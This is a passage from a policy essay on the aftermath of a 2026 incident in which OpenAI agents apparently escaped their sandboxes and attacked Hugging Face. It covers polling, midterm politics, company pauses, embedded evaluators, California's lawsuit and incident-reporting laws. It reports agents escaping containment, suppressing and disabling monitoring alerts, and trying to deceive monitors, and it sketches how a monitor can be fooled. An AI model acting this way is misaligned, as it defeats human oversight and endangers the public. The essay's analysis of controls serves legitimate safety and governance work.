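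A repeat of one survey would be more useful. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to 1,330 adults in February and March and to 1,320 in June and July, finishing two days before OpenAI's disclosure. For an answer that about half of people give, the margin of error on the change between two such samples is

1.96 · √(0.25/1,330 + 0.25/1,320) ≈ 0.038

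A third round of polling could therefore detect a shift of about four percentage points or more, though weighting the answers would make it slightly less precise. But it would measure the combined effect of everything that had happened since July.

How much voters care about AI matters more to politicians than what they believe about it. In Jain's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. A warning shot would mainly have to make AI a higher priority for these voters, since they already think extinction is likely.

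### Jobs, electricity bills and the midterms

The public had other reasons to turn against AI in 2026, some of which predated the intrusion. Lichtenberg reports that opinion on data centres shifted in three trackers in February and March, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. In a later survey, 77% of respondents worried that electricity rates would rise. There were protests against data centres across the country in July, the month of the intrusion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

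People were also concerned about jobs. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and that nearly eight in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup (2026), which ran that survey with Bentley University, found that opinion had shifted most among young adults. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the October poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

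AI became an issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections largely because of data centres, which were prominent in major races by October, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Lichtenberg reports that over the summer the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new sites. People in both parties worried about the speed of AI development, and 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. But few thought either party was better on the issue, so they had little reason to choose a candidate because of it. If AI still ranked as low among voters' priorities as it had in Jain's poll, the July intrusion probably decided few votes.

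Politicians may still pass rules against rogue agents, with the support of voters who mainly dislike data centres. The people who expected a warning shot to work would then be partly right, because the intrusion gave lawmakers a concrete failure to legislate against. But cheaper power may satisfy voters who are worried about their electricity bills, which would weaken the pressure for safety rules.

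### Severity and repetition

A worse incident would attract more attention but might not produce more restraint. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that if a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, developers might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. Investigators might also take months to establish that AI had played a part, and by then many people would have settled on another explanation. In these respects, people may learn more from a moderate incident if the culprit has confessed than from a catastrophe whose cause is disputed.

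Repeated incidents could either increase the pressure to change behaviour or weaken it. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that they will weaken it, because each escape attempt will be slightly more competent than the last, and by then it will be "an old story". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI puts the safety brakes on Astra* took the opposite view in August, after security problems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. It treated the incidents "piling up" as a sign that AI had entered a new phase.

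Both reactions can be reasonable, depending on how much the incidents have in common. Suppose a sceptic starts with a risk estimate of 0.1%, and each incident multiplies the odds by 2.5, about as much as the imagined disaster did in the forecasting study. Eight such incidents would raise the estimate to about 60%. But a multiplier of 2.5 is far too high for moderate incidents, and the calculation also assumes that each incident provides independent evidence. If all eight came from the same kind of badly isolated test network, the sceptic would learn little from the last seven and could reasonably stay near 0.25%.

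By this reasoning, the incidents at other companies should have added more than further ones at OpenAI, because they ruled out one careless developer as the explanation. The same applies to the July incident at the UK AI Security Institute that *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines, since it involved an Anthropic model. Between 26 August and 11 September, OpenAI published notices covering three incidents, and few people outside the field could have explained how the second differed from the third.

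OpenAI's second pause in 2026 was in some ways broader than its first, probably because another escape meant that its fixes had failed. The public had no such reason to treat the second escape as more serious. Outsiders heard about it two and a half weeks after Coxon's resignation, when the possible end of humanity was already in the news, so one more agent on the internet must have seemed minor by comparison.

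## What would hold an AI slowdown in place

Public attention is too erratic to keep a slowdown going for long. A slowdown is more likely to last if someone has to publicly cancel a commitment before work can speed up again. The available commitments differ mainly in who can cancel them.

### Measures a company can adopt alone

| Measure | What it binds | Who can undo it | When it lapses | Main cost |
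|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written restart conditions | The decision to resume work | Executives or the board | Whenever they rewrite the conditions | Longer pauses |
| Stops by default | Every job connected to the system | Engineers with their managers' approval | When someone removes the stop or exempts a job | Work lost to false alarms |
| Reserved money or computing power | A share of the company's resources | Executives | Often at the next budget | Fewer resources for products |
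| Pay tied to safety | Senior managers | The board | Often at the yearly pay review | A motive to hide incidents |
| Protection for staff who object | Managers who might retaliate | The company, or lawmakers if it is a legal right | No fixed date | Some risk to confidential information |

A company that writes its restart conditions before an incident has less room to decide, under commercial pressure, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers seem to have written few such conditions. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a search through developers' safety frameworks and the policy research on them. The search found that companies had committed to numbers for how capable a model must be before they act, but not for what must be true before they resume. It relied on an AI model, so it may have missed something.

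In 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

Before the July intrusion, OpenAI had withdrawn its staff's access to a model built for long tasks, because the model had got around its sandbox. Before restoring access, the company replayed past episodes of misbehaviour under new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the replay tested the new safeguards only against failures that had already happened.

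A stronger condition would include a number that outsiders could check. Suppose a company wants to run 1,200 agents, as many as METR found on the message board in July, and to expect less than one escape. Each agent's chance of escaping must then be below 1 in 1,200. By the formula used for Cruise's cars, the company would need about

3 · 1,200 = 3,600

independent red-team attempts without an escape to show this with 95% confidence. Real attempts are not independent, since one undiscovered gap could let every agent out, so 3,600 would be a minimum.

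### Stops that need no decision

An ordinary alarm requires someone to decide to halt the work, whereas a stop by default requires someone to decide to continue, so inaction favours caution. OpenAI's automatic halt and its Control Room both follow this principle.

Automatic halts work only if the signal that triggers them is reliable. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state noted OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A system that halts when its monitor goes silent would catch an agent that switches the monitor off, but not one that suppresses the alerts and leaves the monitor apparently running. To catch the second kind of agent, the company could also plant fake violations at random times and halt the work whenever the monitor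 failed to report one.

If the company had to log every change to the stop's settings and show the log to an outsider, managers would find it harder to weaken the stop quietly.

### Budgets, pay and staff

OpenAI appears to have broken one promise about computing power. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team, which would spend four years working out how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team about ten months later, after both leaders had left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Computing power set aside for safety is more secure when the company can't do other work without it. For example, if models may run only under monitoring, the computing power for monitoring grows with the work, and nobody has to argue for it in each budget.

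Executive pay is a weaker tool. Microsoft tied part of its leaders' pay to security milestones, but a board can revise such a formula each year. A formula that rewards few incidents also gives executives a reason not to look for them. It would be better to reward controls that outsiders have tried and failed to break, and to delay the bonus by several years, because a weakness can stay hidden for that long.

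Staff who object have some legal protection in California. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious risks for reporting a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection doesn't cover reports to private safety organizations, and OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in the autumn of sharing information with one. It also may not help an engineer who fears a moderate breach, since the law addresses catastrophes.

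### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could tell the public whether a company's controls still work after the publicity ends. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Two months later the company announced a pilot with four organizations, but NPR found its terms much more restrictive than the pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

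Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, the fourth group, studies how models work internally and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

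Some of the publication terms protect the evaluators' independence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

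The limits on access are already a problem. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Outside researchers said this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to accept it, but also say plainly that it falls short of Altman's pledge. The pilot's short length is the larger weakness for a lasting slowdown. Apollo's four months will end by about spring 2027, too soon to show whether OpenAI's controls last. Evaluators would need access for several years, under a contract that the company could not end just because it disliked a report.

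More outside testing also creates more places from which a model can escape. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests at two external partners. Having evaluators work on the company's premises avoids some of this risk, but only if the company's own systems contain the model.

### Public notices and insurance

A less demanding measure would require companies to announce the start, scope and end of a pause within a few days. They would not need to describe any security flaw. This wouldn't lengthen a pause, but outsiders would not have gone three weeks in October with no way to know that OpenAI had resumed training. A company could drop a voluntary promise to make these announcements as easily as any other, so the requirement belongs in law or in a contract with evaluators.

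Insurers could also press developers to maintain their safeguards. Business policies often run for a year, so an insurer would check a developer's safeguards at every renewal and could charge more if they had weakened. This works only if the developer is liable for the harm its agents do and the insurer can estimate the risk. The chance of a disaster is hard to estimate from a few years of sandbox escapes, and an insurer that cannot price a risk may exclude it from the policy.

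### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July intrusion, under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used an environment with known flaws to test models it knew were dangerous. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

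OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. It also cited the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its company, for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be

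80 · 2 · $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI took in that much about every eight minutes in the second quarter. If the court instead counted each misled customer, a million customers would cost each defendant $2.5 billion.

The order would matter more than the money because it could make some of OpenAI's voluntary controls compulsory, and OpenAI would then need the court's permission to drop them. Such an order can last indefinitely, although a judge may change it if the facts or the law change, and a settlement might set an end date. The suit does not bind OpenAI to anything until there is a judgment, a settlement or an interim order. Past consent orders also suggest that a company may break an order early on if nobody checks that it is complying.

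OpenAI was already under a legal agreement with California when its agents escaped. When the state cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI made a binding promise that an internal committee would review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The July agents ran on research models that OpenAI never planned to release, so a committee focused on products could easily have missed them.

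Any order in this case would bind only OpenAI. A few days earlier, four nonprofit groups had filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. An order against all five would give each company less reason to fear falling behind the others if it slowed down. But private groups that sue under this law, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property themselves.

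### Duties to report incidents

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, and power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026 |

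None of these duties has an expiry date, but state lawmakers can weaken their own laws, and Congress could override both states. Reporting is a small burden compared with a pause, but reporting alone doesn't require a company to slow down.

Most of the duties also begin too late to help after a moderate incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that all four of the EU's categories of serious incident require something to have already gone wrong, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. In California, even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

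California's exception for models that deceive their developer might cover the July intrusion, since the state alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive monitors. But OpenAI is the first to judge whether an incident is reportable. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code, says that its risk assessments cover released models, but cover models used internally only "in some cases".

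Congress has not filled the gap. Every unfinished bill lapses in January 2027, when the members elected in November take office, though they could reintroduce old proposals. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. That ban would have done little about the July agents, because they were never going to be released.

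### A regime modelled on nuclear power and aviation

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stronger system, copied from the way the United States handles incidents in nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It has three phases:

1. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in the argument counts as an incident.
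2. The developer reports an incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency can coordinate an emergency response.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model. It can then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

The definition of an incident is the most useful part because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. An OpenAI agent reached the internet on 26 May, and staff saw signs of it that month. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that its agents could not reach the internet, it would have had to report this to the agency more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

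Ortega's proposal, though, covers only models that are open to the public. He notes that developers could in principle also write such arguments for internal use, but lawmakers would have to require this for the regime to catch another incident like July's. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect, because nobody can yet reliably explain why a model did what it did.

A law requiring all developers to adopt the same fix would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards has a similar aim, but does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass it. Such a law would last until lawmakers repealed it, but a later government could underfund or understaff the agency enforcing it.

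Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents a government should escalate. They applied the criteria to ten cases and found that five warranted an international response, two an alert and three neither. Because they chose the cases themselves, the exercise is better at showing where the criteria fail than how often they would work.

Two of the criteria would help after a moderate incident. Under one, a developer's loss of control over a model triggers escalation even if no harm has followed, much as countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Under the other, incidents with a common cause count as a single incident. OpenAI's 80 losses of control may each have looked minor, but a regulator who had counted them together would have had reason to act. EU rules already require banks to count related computer failures together.

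### How binding measures could backfire

Rules written soon after an incident may address only the failure that prompted them. OpenAI's fixes had this weakness, and the agent that escaped in September found a gap they had left. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by specifying a result, such as showing that agents cannot leave the test environment, and letting engineers choose the method. Ortega's definition of an incident also adapts, because developers must write a new safety argument for each new model. Waiting does not guarantee a better rule. California wrote SB 53 before any such intrusion, and its thresholds fit a catastrophe much better than they fit the events of July.

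Compliance can also become a formality. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but the company decides what is acceptable, so it would be hard to show that it had broken the promise. The best protection is an outsider who can demand records and test the controls by attacking them. California learned of about three times as many losses of control as OpenAI had published, and METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in the company's systems that it then had to fix.

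The hardest objection to answer is that compulsory pauses would discourage companies from reporting incidents. Let D be the cost of the pause, p the chance that somebody else discovers an incident the company has hidden, and F the penalty for hiding it. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

D < p · (D + F)

At the hypothetical $60 million a week used earlier, a two-week pause costs $120 million. If one in four hidden incidents is discovered, the penalty for hiding one must exceed $360 million, on top of the pause, to make reporting worthwhile. With a fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation of SB 53, reporting would be worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were above 99%. California's lawsuit may further discourage reporting, because the state is using OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents against the company.

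Aviation authorities deal with this by investigating near misses without assigning blame. An AI law could similarly halve the compulsory pause for companies that report promptly. In the example, that would reduce the necessary penalty from $360 million to $120 million. The EU can already fine a company more than either amount, because its limit of 3% of annual revenue would be about $800 million for OpenAI at its second-quarter pace.
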